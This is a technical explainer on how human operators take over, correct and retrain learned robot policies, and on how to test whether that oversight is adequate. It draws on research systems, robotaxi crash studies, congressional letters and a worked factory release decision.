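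## Taking over, correcting the robot and training on the corrections

An operator who responds to a robot's request for help often has to move the robot. For example, if an arm is hanging a mug on a holder and the handle is about to miss the hook, the operator can take control from the policy, correct the movement and then hand control back. The arm can make an unintended movement during either handover. The operator's actions can also become training data, which may prevent the robot from repeating the mistake but may teach it a new one if the correction is bad.

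### Stopping the policy's motion

In the simplest takeover, the arm stops and the operator studies the scene before their device starts to move the arm. This suits the mug task, because an arm on a fixed base can usually stay paused. Taking over while the arm is moving saves a few seconds, but the arm may still be carrying out the policy's plan.

A policy that issues actions in chunks has already planned the next second or two when the operator takes over. *Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TIDE, a two-armed system whose policy plans 50 steps at a time, or about 1.7 seconds. If an arm moving at 20 centimetres per second carried out a whole chunk after the operator took over, it would travel another 33 centimetres. TIDE therefore clears all queued actions whenever control switches between the policy and the operator.

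Clearing the queue doesn't remove an action that is still on its way to the robot. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, trained policies on up to 96 robots that received their actions from a data centre. Most deliveries took 200 to 250 milliseconds, including any wait for the computation, so an action computed before a takeover could arrive after it. Their software labels each action with the robot process that requested it, and a restarted robot ignores actions meant for the process that crashed. If the label also changed at every takeover, the robot could ignore actions requested before the takeover in the same way.

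The operator and the policy could also share control, with the robot carrying out a weighted average of their actions:

action = α × operator's action + (1 − α) × policy's action

Blending the operator's commands with the policy's can smooth a small correction, but it fails when the two sets of commands follow different plans. If the policy steers left around an obstacle and the operator steers right, an equal blend drives the robot straight into it. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) gives another reason to leave the person in full control, which is that people need to see the machine respond to what they do. If control keeps switching back and forth, the machine seems to lag and they may overcorrect, much as pilots sometimes make an aircraft oscillate while trying to steady it.

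### Matching the operator's hand to the gripper

When the operator picks up a handheld controller, it is almost never in the position that corresponds to the gripper's. If the arm copied the controller's absolute position, it would jump. The usual remedy is to copy only the movement since the takeover:

target position = gripper position at takeover + (hand position now − hand position at takeover)

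The bracketed term is zero at the moment of takeover, so the arm stays where it is. TIDE and PHIL both use this kind of relative control. PHIL, which Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) present in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, also aligns the controller's orientation with the gripper's.

If the operator's trigger is open while the robot is holding the mug, the gripper in a carelessly designed system will drop it when the operator takes over. It is safer to leave the gripper's fingers as they are until the operator deliberately opens or closes them.

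### Correcting and handing back

The operator should keep control until the robot is in a state that the policy's training data covers. With the mug, that means turning the handle towards the hook and returning to a position that also occurs in the demonstrations. If the operator hands back control as soon as the immediate danger is over, the policy may start from a position outside its training data and fail again.

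Sometimes the arm cannot repair the scene. A dropped mug may land on its side, where even a human operator controlling the robot finds it hard to pick up. ARMADA, the system in which several robots share operators, then rewinds the robot to an earlier point in its run while a person puts the objects back. Yu and colleagues choose the latest point at which the robot's mismatch with the demonstrations was at most a fifth of its current value.

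Rewinding therefore requires somebody on site, so a remote operator can't do it alone. That person also has to reach into the workspace of a moving arm. A safe version would hold the arm in a protective stop until the person has stepped back.

In PHIL, the operator controls the arm while holding down a trigger, and releasing the trigger immediately returns control to the policy. This is convenient in a laboratory, but on a factory machine, letting go of a hold-to-run control stops the movement. An operator who drops PHIL's controller returns the arm to the policy they have just overruled. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, the driver could take over by turning the wheel but had to press a button to hand control back. Near people, letting go should pause the robot, and restarting the policy should require a separate, deliberate action.

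When handing control back to the policy, the operator normally can't tell what it will do next. PHIL helps by computing the policy's plan throughout the takeover and displaying it in a headset, so the operator can check it before letting go. But the plan updates only every half second, and the operator may move the gripper 10 centimetres in that time. Holding the arm still for a moment before releasing the trigger would avoid a jerk back towards an outdated path.

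### HG-DAgger and Sirius

Corrections are valuable as training data because they begin where the policy went wrong, and demonstrations seldom contain such states. An earlier method, DAgger, collected an expert's actions while a weighted coin toss decided at each step whether the expert's or the policy's action went ahead. HG-DAgger (the first two letters stand for "human-gated") replaces the coin toss with the person's judgement:

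1. Train a first policy on demonstrations.
2. Run the policy while a person watches.
3. When the person sees the robot enter an unsafe state, he or she takes over, steers it back to a safe one and returns control.
4. Save what the robot observed and what the person did during the takeover, and note how uncertain the policy was when it began.
5. Add these examples to all the earlier data and train the policy again.
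6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

If D is the training set, oₜ the robot's observation at step t and aₜ the person's action, each round makes the update

D ← D ∪ {(oₜ, aₜ) : the person is in control at step t}

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Every method started with 10,000 demonstrated actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or training on further demonstrations, judged by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the policy had control more of the time. They also ran tests on a real car with simulated obstacles and a safety driver.

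According to a footnote, the method is unsuitable if the person can't quickly recognise and react to an unsafe situation. That excludes many remote operators, who may take over too late to prevent harm, although their corrections may still be useful for training.

HG-DAgger discards all the actions the policy took by itself. Sirius, a later system for robot arms, keeps them but gives them different weights. Wan and colleagues say the weights depend on how reliable the robot has been in a given state. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), Sirius treats a takeover both as a correction and as evidence of how far the person trusted the robot. The robot's actions in the seconds just before a takeover are suspect because the person was about to intervene, while those in a long stretch without interruption were probably acceptable.

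Weighting matters because corrections are rare. If a person supplied 500 of 10,000 recorded steps and the policy supplied the rest, each of the person's steps would need 19 times the weight of a policy step for corrections to make up half of the total training weight.

### Which actions count as corrections

Action chunks make it harder to separate the person's actions from the policy's. If an operator takes over after ten steps of a 30-step chunk, the first ten recorded actions are part of the policy's mistake. *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses a chunk as a correction only if a person supplied every action in it. It also skips the first few starting points after each takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or move abruptly. Each chunk lasts one second, so a two-second correction gives at most about one second of usable starting points, and a quick nudge gives none.

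On the 96 robots, these corrections were used only to produce a starting policy. After that, the robots learned from their own successful runs without any more human actions. When a robot failed, the software searched the fleet's successes for similar moments and trained on those more often. People still marked each run as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger.

The table gives success rates over 120 trials per task on two robots that had not supplied training data. Only the phone-packaging task used all 96 robots, and the other tasks used 16 or 32 in the last stage.

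| Task | Demonstrations only | Plus corrections on one robot | Plus corrections on several robots | Plus the fleet's own successes | Human operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 35.8% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0% | 76.7% | 85.8% | 98.3% | 82.5% |
| Charging a phone | 15.8% | 0.8% | 60.0% | 97.5% | 71.7% |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3% | 1.7% | 81.7% | 93.3% | 83.3% |
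| Packaging a phone | 1.7% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 98.3% | 75.0% |

Corrections from several robots raised the average success rate from 36 to 81 percent. But corrections from a single robot ruined the stool assembly policy, possibly because the policy learned the habits of one operator and the peculiarities of one machine. Success at stool assembly also fell back to 63 percent when the corrections came from 16 robots, possibly because people can watch only so many robots at once.

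The last column shows that the person who takes over can fail too. Six operators each attempted every task 20 times and failed about one attempt in five. On phone packaging, the best two each succeeded 19 times and the worst five times. The criteria were strict (in most tasks, eight seconds without progress counted as a failure), but the policy had to meet them as well. An operator's action is therefore not always right, and a company that trains on corrections should know how well each operator does the task.

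### Updating the policy during deployment

TIDE trains the policy while the robot is working, whereas most correction systems collect data first and retrain later. It produces a new version of the policy after every five successful attempts, and the robot loads it before the next attempt. The process took less than an hour per task on eight data-centre GPUs.

TIDE also learns from what the policy did well. It labels each chunk as human or policy and leaves out mixed ones. When the robot was inserting a screwdriver bit into a holder, people controlled only 3.7 percent of the recorded steps, so TIDE samples human and policy chunks equally to keep the policy's data from outweighing the corrections. When the robot works alone, the policy receives the "human" label, which steers it towards acting as a person would.

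Gu and colleagues gave each policy 20 unassisted attempts at each of four tasks: inserting the bit, folding a towel, hanging a towel and packing a chain into a box. On bit insertion, TIDE completed 80 percent of the stages, compared with 65 percent without the labels and 67.5 percent when it learned only from human chunks. Each attempt had two stages, so the differences are six and five stages out of 40.

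A more informative comparison is with a policy trained by the same method on an ordinary schedule. It stayed fixed while people collected corrections for the same length of time, and learned from them only afterwards. In 20 attempts at each task, TIDE completed the same number of bit insertions as this policy, one more attempt on each towel task, and two more on the chain. Updating during work makes improvements available sooner, but there is little evidence that the final policy is better.

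TIDE's training data includes only successful attempts, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge may bias it. It excludes attempts that fail, run out of time or end in a stop, so the policy learns nothing from what went wrong. A site should at least keep those recordings for its safety staff.

### Intervening before the mistake

Corrections made after a failure can teach a robot to make recovery movements even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, if operators mostly take over after a missed grasp, their corrections begin by backing away, and the policy may start to back away from good grasps too. To avoid this, PHIL shows the policy's planned path in the operator's headset so that the operator can step in earlier.

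PHIL also changes the training. During a takeover it pairs each plan that the operator rejected with what the robot did instead, starting from the same moment. It then minimises

−log σ(β × [error on the rejected plan − error on the correction])

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the method separates the two. "Error" measures how poorly the policy reproduces a sequence of actions, so training pushes the policy towards the correction and away from its own plan.

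Jiang and colleagues compared PHIL with HG-DAgger on real tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. Each condition had five correction episodes and 25 test attempts. PHIL raised average success from 44.0 to 70.3 percent with one type of policy and from 57.8 to 76.9 percent with a vision-language-action model. But only the PHIL operators had the preview, so these averages combine its effect with that of the other difference between the methods. A second comparison, using the fewest demonstrations, separates the two effects.

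| Training method | Operators' preview | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | None | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37% |
| HG-DAgger | Always | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40% |
| HG-DAgger | In two of five episodes | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52% |
| PHIL | None | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% | 31% |
| PHIL | Always | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% | 54% |
| PHIL | In two of five episodes | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% | 12% |

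The preview alone gave no consistent gain. It helped a lot when combined with PHIL's training method, reaching 54 percent, but ordinary HG-DAgger did almost as well, reaching 52 percent with a mixture of early and late corrections. The policy trained with PHIL's method performed very badly when given the same mixture. A company without tight control over how its operators intervene would probably do better with HG-DAgger, the older method.

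Jiang and colleagues report that early corrections reduced unnecessary recoveries by roughly a factor of ten. However, they counted recoveries only in successful attempts and did not measure whether the preview helped operators prevent accidents. The headset displays 1.5 seconds of motion, so an operator who needs one second to react has at most half a second left. The policy also makes a new plan every half second, so the robot may never follow the later part of a displayed path.

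### Letting software choose the correction

UniIntervene++ uses software to do most of the operator's job when a policy is learning by reinforcement, since such policies fail almost constantly at first. A scheduler, which is a small network that learns during training, chooses among three controllers: the policy, a controller that steers the gripper back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and a program of set movements based on the estimated positions of the objects. The scheduler estimates the future reward from each option, subtracts a penalty for using help instead of the policy, and picks the option with the highest score. A person can override all three controllers.

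UniIntervene++ reserves periods in which the policy has to work alone, because a scheduler that compared only results might keep choosing the reliable helpers and never give the policy a chance to improve. These periods get longer after several good results and shorter after a safety interruption. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent during training, and its success rate when working alone rose from zero to 88 percent.

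Lin and colleagues tested four systems on five tasks, with 60 attempts at each task after training.

| System | Who or what corrects the policy during training | Success after training | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | A person | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | Guidance from one demonstration, with human help | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | A recovery policy trained beforehand, with human help | 83.7% | 18.8% |
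| UniIntervene++ | Two automatic helpers, with a person as backstop | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The drop in human control is impressive, but the robot still received help in 56 percent of training steps. Most of the benefit seems to come from the helpers themselves rather than from the timing of their help. On two tasks, choosing among the controllers at random with fixed probabilities still gave success rates of 75 and 80 percent, compared with 88 and 85 percent for the full system. Without the program of set movements, both success rates fell to zero. Somebody presumably has to prepare that program for each new task.

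The person's job also changes. Human takeovers came mainly early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The person controlled the robot for only 0.8 percent of steps but had to watch it for longer, and attention tends to fade when someone rarely has to act.

### What a falling intervention rate can mean

The intervention rate depends on how often the robot needs help and how often someone notices. Developers often present a falling rate as progress, but it can also fall because people notice fewer problems. In this invented example, each row covers 100 tasks.

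| Situation | Tasks that need help | Takeovers | Failures nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Better policy, same attention | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Same policy, less attention | 20 | 9 | 11 |

Takeovers halve in both of the later situations, but in one of them missed failures rise more than fivefold. The takeover rate can also fall because the day's tasks were easier, operators have learned to tolerate clumsy behaviour, or a monitor has become less sensitive.

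ARMADA's results show why the starting rate matters when comparing drops in intervention rate. Yu and colleagues compared ARMADA with Sirius on four tasks, including pouring marbles and hanging a mug. They started with 50 demonstrations per task and ran three rounds of trials, fine-tuning after the first and second. ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. But ARMADA's rate had more room to fall because it started higher, as rewinding requires more human work at first.

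Success rates rose at the same time, and ARMADA's gain was more than four times that of Sirius, so a better policy is the most likely explanation for the falling rate. Gains were noticeably smaller without rewinding, which suggests that returning to a recoverable state produces better corrections. Some failures remained because the policy misjudged how the mug was rotated or how deep the cup sat in the gripper, and more corrections of the arm's movement probably won't fix these perception errors.

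TIDE's intervention rate also fell during the bit-insertion session. Gu and colleagues warn that this drop alone can't distinguish learning from other changes over time, and they measure the policy in separate attempts without human help. This is the right approach, because an operator's inattention can't improve the result of a test in which nobody may intervene. A site that can't run such tests should at least count the failures that operators missed and publish the count with the intervention rate.

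Neither figure measures harm. In TIDE's tests, an attempt that ends in a safety stop gets the same score as one that runs out of time at the same stage. In the stool task, poking the table counts as a failure, just as dropping a screw does. The papers report no injuries or near misses, and don't record how often an operator took over too late or made things worse. Nearly all the experiments took place at a table, with skilled people who knew they were taking part in a test. Although the experiments are good evidence that corrections can improve a policy, they give little reason to expect that a tired operator who is also overseeing six other robots would stop an arm before it hit someone.

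### Testing each new version

Training on corrections can make a policy much worse. The success rate at stool assembly fell from 63 percent to under 2 percent after training on one robot's corrections, and success with PHIL's method fell to zero on the carrot task with mixed data. Training on the robots' own successes can also make a policy worse. With eight robots, it reduced success at phone packaging from 79 to 71 percent, although it helped when there were more robots.

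TIDE loads each new version of the policy between attempts, and Gu and colleagues describe no test before it controls the robot. That may be acceptable in a laboratory with an expert at the controls, but in a workplace a new version should first pass a fixed set of trials in a guarded area. Waiting for these trials would take time but have few other drawbacks, since TIDE's final policies were only slightly better than those trained after data collection.

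Even a short test can reveal a collapse in a policy's success rate. A policy that still succeeded 63 percent of the time would fail all ten attempts in fewer than one in 20,000 ten-attempt tests. Small declines take many more attempts to detect. Reliably detecting a fall from 80 to 75 percent takes about 1,100 attempts with each version, so the site should keep comparing versions after release and be able to return to the old one quickly.

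The site also has to recheck the monitor, because engineers set its alarm threshold using runs of the old policy. Operators should know when a new version is running, because they have learned where the old one tended to fail and the new one may fail somewhere else.

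## Testing whether human correction is adequate

Before a company lets one person oversee more robots, it should estimate how much harm would still get past that person. Operators prevent some harm and cause some themselves, so the estimate has two parts:

remaining harm = hazard rate × (1 − share corrected) + harm caused by operators

A hazard here is a situation that would end in injury or damage if nobody stepped in. Suppose operators notice 90 percent of hazards, act in time on 80 percent of the ones they notice, and correctly handle 95 percent of the ones they act on in time. They then correct 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 68 percent of hazards and leave about 32 percent uncorrected.

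Out of 1,000 hazards, 100 go unnoticed, 180 get a late response and 36 get a wrong one. Lateness is the biggest problem in this example. If operators acted in time on 95 percent of the hazards they noticed, 19 percent of all hazards would get through, compared with 28 percent if they were no faster but every timely response was correct.

The harm operators cause matters more as the policy improves. Suppose hazards arise once in 100 hours and operators cause damage once in 2,000 hours, for example by steering an arm into a shelf. Over 10,000 hours, supervision reduces the number of damaging events from 100 to about 37, including five that operators cause. If a better policy produces only one hazard in 10,000 hours but operators keep taking over as often as before, supervision raises the expected number of damaging events from one to about five. A company in that position should restrict when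 operators may take over.

### When the policy and the person fail together

The 68 percent figure is reliable only if it comes from situations in which the policy fails. Operators usually perform worse in those situations than they do on average, because the darkness or odd scene that confuses the policy often confuses them too.

Suppose a robot does a tenth of its tasks in poor light. The policy creates a hazard in 1 of every 1,000 tasks in good light and 20 of every 1,000 in poor light. The operator misses 10 percent of hazards in good light and 50 percent in poor light, which averages 14 percent over all tasks. Multiplying the average hazard rate by the average miss rate gives about four missed hazards in 10,000 tasks. Calculating each condition separately and adding the results gives about 11, because most hazards arise in poor light, where the operator misses a larger share of them.

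A runtime monitor that uses the same cameras has the same weakness. Tests should therefore include many difficult scenes, with results reported separately for each condition.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a robot passes n independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

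At that rate, n successes in a row would happen only one time in 20. The table applies this calculation to Ding and colleagues' link cuts and planned stop trials in the Siemens humanoid cell.

| Trials, all successful | What they could represent | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One way of cutting the link | 63% |
| 12 | All the link cuts so far | 22% |
| 30 | One planned kind of intrusion or emergency stop | 9.5% |
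| 150 | All five planned kinds together | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | A much larger programme | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, that is 100 hours of stopping and restarting the robot. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 trials. To have a good chance of passing, the robot must fail much less often than 1 in 1,000. A robot that fails an average of once in 3,000 stops would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only 37 percent of the time.

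For failures per hour, the same rule gives an upper limit of about 3 divided by the number of hours without a failure. Demonstrating a rate below one in a million hours, the limit for performance level d, would therefore take three million hours without a dangerous failure. Even if the 65,000 hours that Agility's robots have logged contained no such failure, they would only show that the rate is below about one in 22,000 hours. Engineers therefore calculate the reliability of a stop circuit from its parts. For the same reason, the missing failure rate for a humanoid's balance controller is hard to establish by testing.

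The formula also assumes that the trials resemble real work, so three thousand stops from a standing position provide almost no evidence about stops in mid-stride.

Researchers are trying to reduce the number of trials by choosing them carefully. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* uses 118 selected traffic situations, each lasting 15 seconds. It weights each situation, converts the passes and failures into an estimated accident rate, and compares that rate with that of human drivers. This avoids billions of miles of driving, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the situations and weights are chosen. If the 118 situations were an ordinary random sample, passing all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of 2.5 percent.

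It is much easier to show by testing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known about, which is a good reason to have outsiders do the testing. They covered only the vehicle, and an equivalent test of a vehicle together with its remote operators would be very useful.

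### Staged hazards, link cuts and surprise drills

Engineers can use recorded scenes to measure whether remote agents answer correctly, but this doesn't test the cameras, the link or the stop. Staging a hazard on the real robot tests all of these together. Engineers might put a part too heavy for the gripper into the bin, or lower a dummy arm into the workspace, and record whether the operator notices, acts in time and does the right thing.

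Staged hazards have to be harmless, so they leave out the worst cases, and they include only problems that somebody thought of. They also have to occur far more often than real hazards to produce enough data, which keeps operators unusually alert. The measured share of hazards that operators correct is therefore probably too high.

Cutting the communication link tests what the robot does when nobody can reach it. The humanoid passed all twelve of these tests, but a link that slows down without failing may be more dangerous. If every message took 180 milliseconds, just under the cell's watchdog limit, the robot would keep walking while its stop commands arrived late. Ding and colleagues left the effect of lost messages to a later study. A thorough test would add delay in small steps and cut the link at chosen points in the stride.

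Their measurement plan is worth copying. It puts high-speed video, the robot's logs and the network's logs on one clock, so engineers can tell whether a late stop came from the sensor, the network or the legs. A site could measure the operator's response time in the same way by also logging when the operator's screen changed and when the operator pressed a key.

In a surprise stop drill, a staff member has to stop the robot when someone gives an unannounced signal. The drill measures how long people take to find the button when they are busy with something else. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Markey describes such a drill. The closest practices in their letters are Waymo's recertification of every agent every six months, May Mobility's live observation of agents by managers, and Zoox's regular performance tests. Agents usually do better when they know they are being tested,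 so these checks probably show people near their best.

Drills carry some risk because a humanoid may fall when it stops. Too many drills may also lead staff to mistake a real emergency for another drill. A site could run most drills with the robot standing still and only a few with it moving.

### Replaying takeovers without the person

A takeover doesn't show what would have happened without it. To find out, engineers can load the moment before the takeover into a simulator, let the policy continue and see whether damage follows. If damage follows in ten of 100 replayed takeovers, about ten were necessary, and the other 90 took up time and exposed the robot to operator error.

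Waymo has used a related method, replacing human drivers with its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent of them when it replaced the other driver.

The accuracy of a replay depends on how realistic the simulator is after the recording ends. Other drivers may react differently to a car that keeps moving, and a simulated cup may not slip the way a real wet cup does. Replays of takeovers also leave out hazards that nobody noticed, so engineers have to add the accidents and near misses that operators failed to prevent.

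Training can also make the test unreliable. Motional writes that path plans reviewed by its agents can become training data. A policy that has trained on a particular takeover may pass a replay of that takeover without having improved in other situations, so a company should set some takeovers aside for testing only.

### What the crash record of robotaxis shows

Robotaxis have by far the best field data. The latest peer-reviewed comparison for Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), is by company researchers and covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares crashes from Waymo's mandatory federal reports with police-reported crashes of human drivers, matched by vehicle type, road type and location.

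Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers that involved injuries, suspected serious injuries or airbag deployments. The largest reduction was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, which were 96 percent less common (95 percent confidence interval, 87 to 99 percent). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less common, and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than for human drivers.

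*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. The researchers read descriptions of hundreds of crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68 percent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The gap ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher.

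The reduction in injuries is partly because about half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars can't explain the lower number of crashes. Waymo's own figures, which now cover 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, also show 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

Fatal crashes are rare, so there is still little evidence on whether Waymo has fewer of them than human drivers. Human drivers in Teoh and colleagues' data were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a driver with the average human rate would have a one-in-three chance of the same result. Showing a lower rate would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash, and more if one occurred. Waymo writes that it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical conclusion.

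These studies are strong evidence that Waymo's service, as it runs today, crashes less than human drivers do. But the service includes remote staff, and none of the studies can separate their contribution from that of the software. Waymo credits remote assistance with part of its ability to expand safely. The crash record therefore can't justify having fewer remote staff or giving each of them more cars.

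The federal data make the separation harder still because, as Teoh and colleagues point out, a single code covers both remote driving and remote assistance. In their data, all the crashes coded as having only a remote operator or assistant came from Cruise, which ended its driverless operations in October 2023. All those coded as having no operator came from Waymo, although Waymo also uses remote assistance. They recommend separate codes and a record of who or what was in control just before the impact.

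Some of the harm that remote staff can cause or prevent also does not appear in crash data. A car may not hit anything when it passes a school bus after remote staff give it a wrong answer, or when it blocks an ambulance while waiting for their answer.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human-driven cars. Researchers could similarly compare the mix of types in crashes that happened soon after an answer from remote staff with the mix in all other crashes. To estimate the risk of a crash after an answer, though, they would also need to know how many answers the staff gave.

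### The number that seven companies withheld

Senator Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff step in, and how often their input changes the vehicle's plan. None of them gave a figure. Their letters offer several reasons:

- Waymo considers the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It adds that the raw number of requests says little about the software, because the car usually settles the question before an agent answers.
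- May Mobility writes that its rate changes constantly and that companies don't measure it in a standard way, so publishing it could mislead people.
- Nuro warns that details about its technology and operations could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or disclose confidential information.
- Tesla's letter skips the question and cites trade secrets in general terms.
- Aurora replies only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures.
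- Motional and Zoox give neither a rate nor a specific reason for leaving it out.

Markey's office replies that companies that promote their cars as safer than human drivers owe the public this information. It argues that frequent help would undermine their claims of autonomy. It finds Tesla's silence especially worrying because Tesla's staff can drive the cars.

The companies are right that an intervention rate alone is ambiguous, since it can fall when operators become less attentive, but that is a reason to publish more detail. A useful disclosure would give the number of requests per 1,000 miles, the share that an agent answered before the car moved on, the share of answers that changed the car's plan, and the share of answers that later turned out to be wrong. Markey's office puts too much weight on frequency, because a car that often requests help and waits safely may be less dangerous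 than one that rarely requests it.

Waymo and Tesla already run quality checks that could supply the share of cases handled correctly, one of the three percentages in the residual-harm calculation, but neither company publishes the results.

The letters are no more informative about accidents. Markey also asked for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional answered that it had none. Waymo, replying five weeks after the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin, treated the information as confidential. Tesla did not answer this question either, although two of its cars had already crashed while a remote operator was driving them.

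Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to keep the figures from a regulator, since Aurora, Tesla and Waymo all offered to discuss the matter further in some protected form. NHTSA could collect the data confidentially, using the same definitions for every company, and publish totals for the industry. Until then, the best outside check is a 2025 audit of Waymo's remote assistance by the certification company TÜV SÜD. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its practices follow the industry's guidance. The audit provides evidence about training and procedures, but it doesn't show how often agents are wrong.

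### Humanoids, delivery robots and factory arms

This limited evidence is still better than what exists for other robots, because crash studies need both a count of accidents and a measure of how much the machines were used. Even among robotaxi companies, only Waymo publishes detailed enough mileage.

Nuro, which started out with small delivery vehicles, reports in a letter that it has driven more than 1.7 million autonomous miles on public roads with no at-fault incidents. That record is still consistent with a true rate of up to 1.8 such incidents per million miles, and the letter gives no rate for human drivers for comparison. Robots that deliver on pavements are outside the federal crash-reporting system for road vehicles.

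US employers have to report deaths and severe injuries involving factory arms to OSHA, but not how many hours the robots worked or whether a learned policy was in control, so nobody can calculate an accident rate for learned policies from these reports. Public records on humanoids cover laboratory trials and hours worked behind barriers, but not how often people intervened, how often they were too late, or how often a stop ended in a fall. A factory that wants to reduce supervision therefore has to produce most of its own evidence.

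### A release decision for ten humanoids

Waymo writes that it uses a safety case to decide whether to release new software. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by test results, for why the risk is acceptable. Waymo treats crash statistics as a later check, not as a basis for release. A factory can do the same on a smaller scale. The numbers and thresholds in the following example are invented, and each site would have to set its own.

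A factory runs ten humanoids in guarded cells over two eight-hour shifts, day and evening. On each shift, five supervisors watch two robots each. The factory wants one supervisor to answer calls from all ten. The light curtains, emergency buttons and speed limits will stay as they are, because no affordable trial could show that a supervisor protects people as reliably as these safeguards do. The decision is therefore only about damage inside the cells, such as dropped loads, falls and collisions with the conveyor. The factory will accept at most one damaging event per 500 robot-hours.

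For 38 days, one supervisor works under the proposed arrangement while the other four watch as a silent backup. Engineers count the real hazards by using replays to decide which takeovers were necessary. They also stage another 200 hazards. The supervisors cause no damage themselves.

| | Day | Evening | Both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real hazards | 2 in 3,000 hours | 3 in 3,000 hours | 5 in 6,000 hours |
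| Staged hazards corrected | 124 of 160 | 16 of 40 | 140 of 200 |
| Remaining damage, best estimate | 1 per 6,700 hours | 1 per 1,700 hours | 1 per 4,000 hours |
| Remaining damage, cautious estimate | 1 per 620 hours | 1 per 350 hours | 1 per 890 hours |

The cautious estimate uses the 95 percent limit for each input, including the damage supervisors might cause, although they caused none. The proposal passes for both shifts combined and for the day shift alone, but it fails for the evening shift because in dim light the robots create more hazards and the supervisor corrects only 40 percent of the staged ones. The factory should therefore approve the change for the day shift and keep five supervisors in the evening until it has improved the lighting and repeated the test.

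Even the day result may be too optimistic, because staged hazards were 40 times as common as real ones and probably kept the supervisor alert. The factory therefore adds other requirements, each with a condition for returning to closer supervision.

| Measure | Required before release | Return to five supervisors if |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining damage | Cautious estimate below 1 per 500 robot-hours in that shift | Two damaging events occur within 500 robot-hours |
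| Stops and link cuts | 300 in a row without a fall, spread over all phases of the task | A robot falls during any stop |
| Staged hazards | At least 70% corrected | Fewer than 60% of the latest 50 are corrected |
| Surprise stop drills | 60 in a row with the button pressed within five seconds | Two slow responses occur in a month |
| Calls for help | 95% answered within a minute, with the robot waiting in a stable posture | The share falls below 90% in any week |

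The first trigger would rarely go off by mistake. At the day shift's best estimate, the chance of two damaging events in a given 500 hours is less than 1 in 300. If the rate rose to one event per 100 hours, the trigger would have a 96 percent chance of going off within 500 hours, or about six working days.

The factory should return to closer supervision after changes such as a new version of the policy, a new alarm threshold, a different floor surface or a new kind of part, even if there has been no accident. If a robot touches a person in an unplanned way, all ten robots should stop until the factory understands why.

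The engineer who ran the tests signs the results, and a safety manager who doesn't report to the head of production signs the release. The supervisors also sign that they have practised the new job and consider it workable. The approval expires after six months. Any supervisor can restore the old arrangement immediately, but only the safety manager can then end it.

This works only if the other four supervisors are still available. Uber brought back the second operator in each test car only after the crash in Tempe. For the first few months, the factory should give its four spare supervisors other work near the cells and have them practise regularly, so they can return to their screens within minutes.
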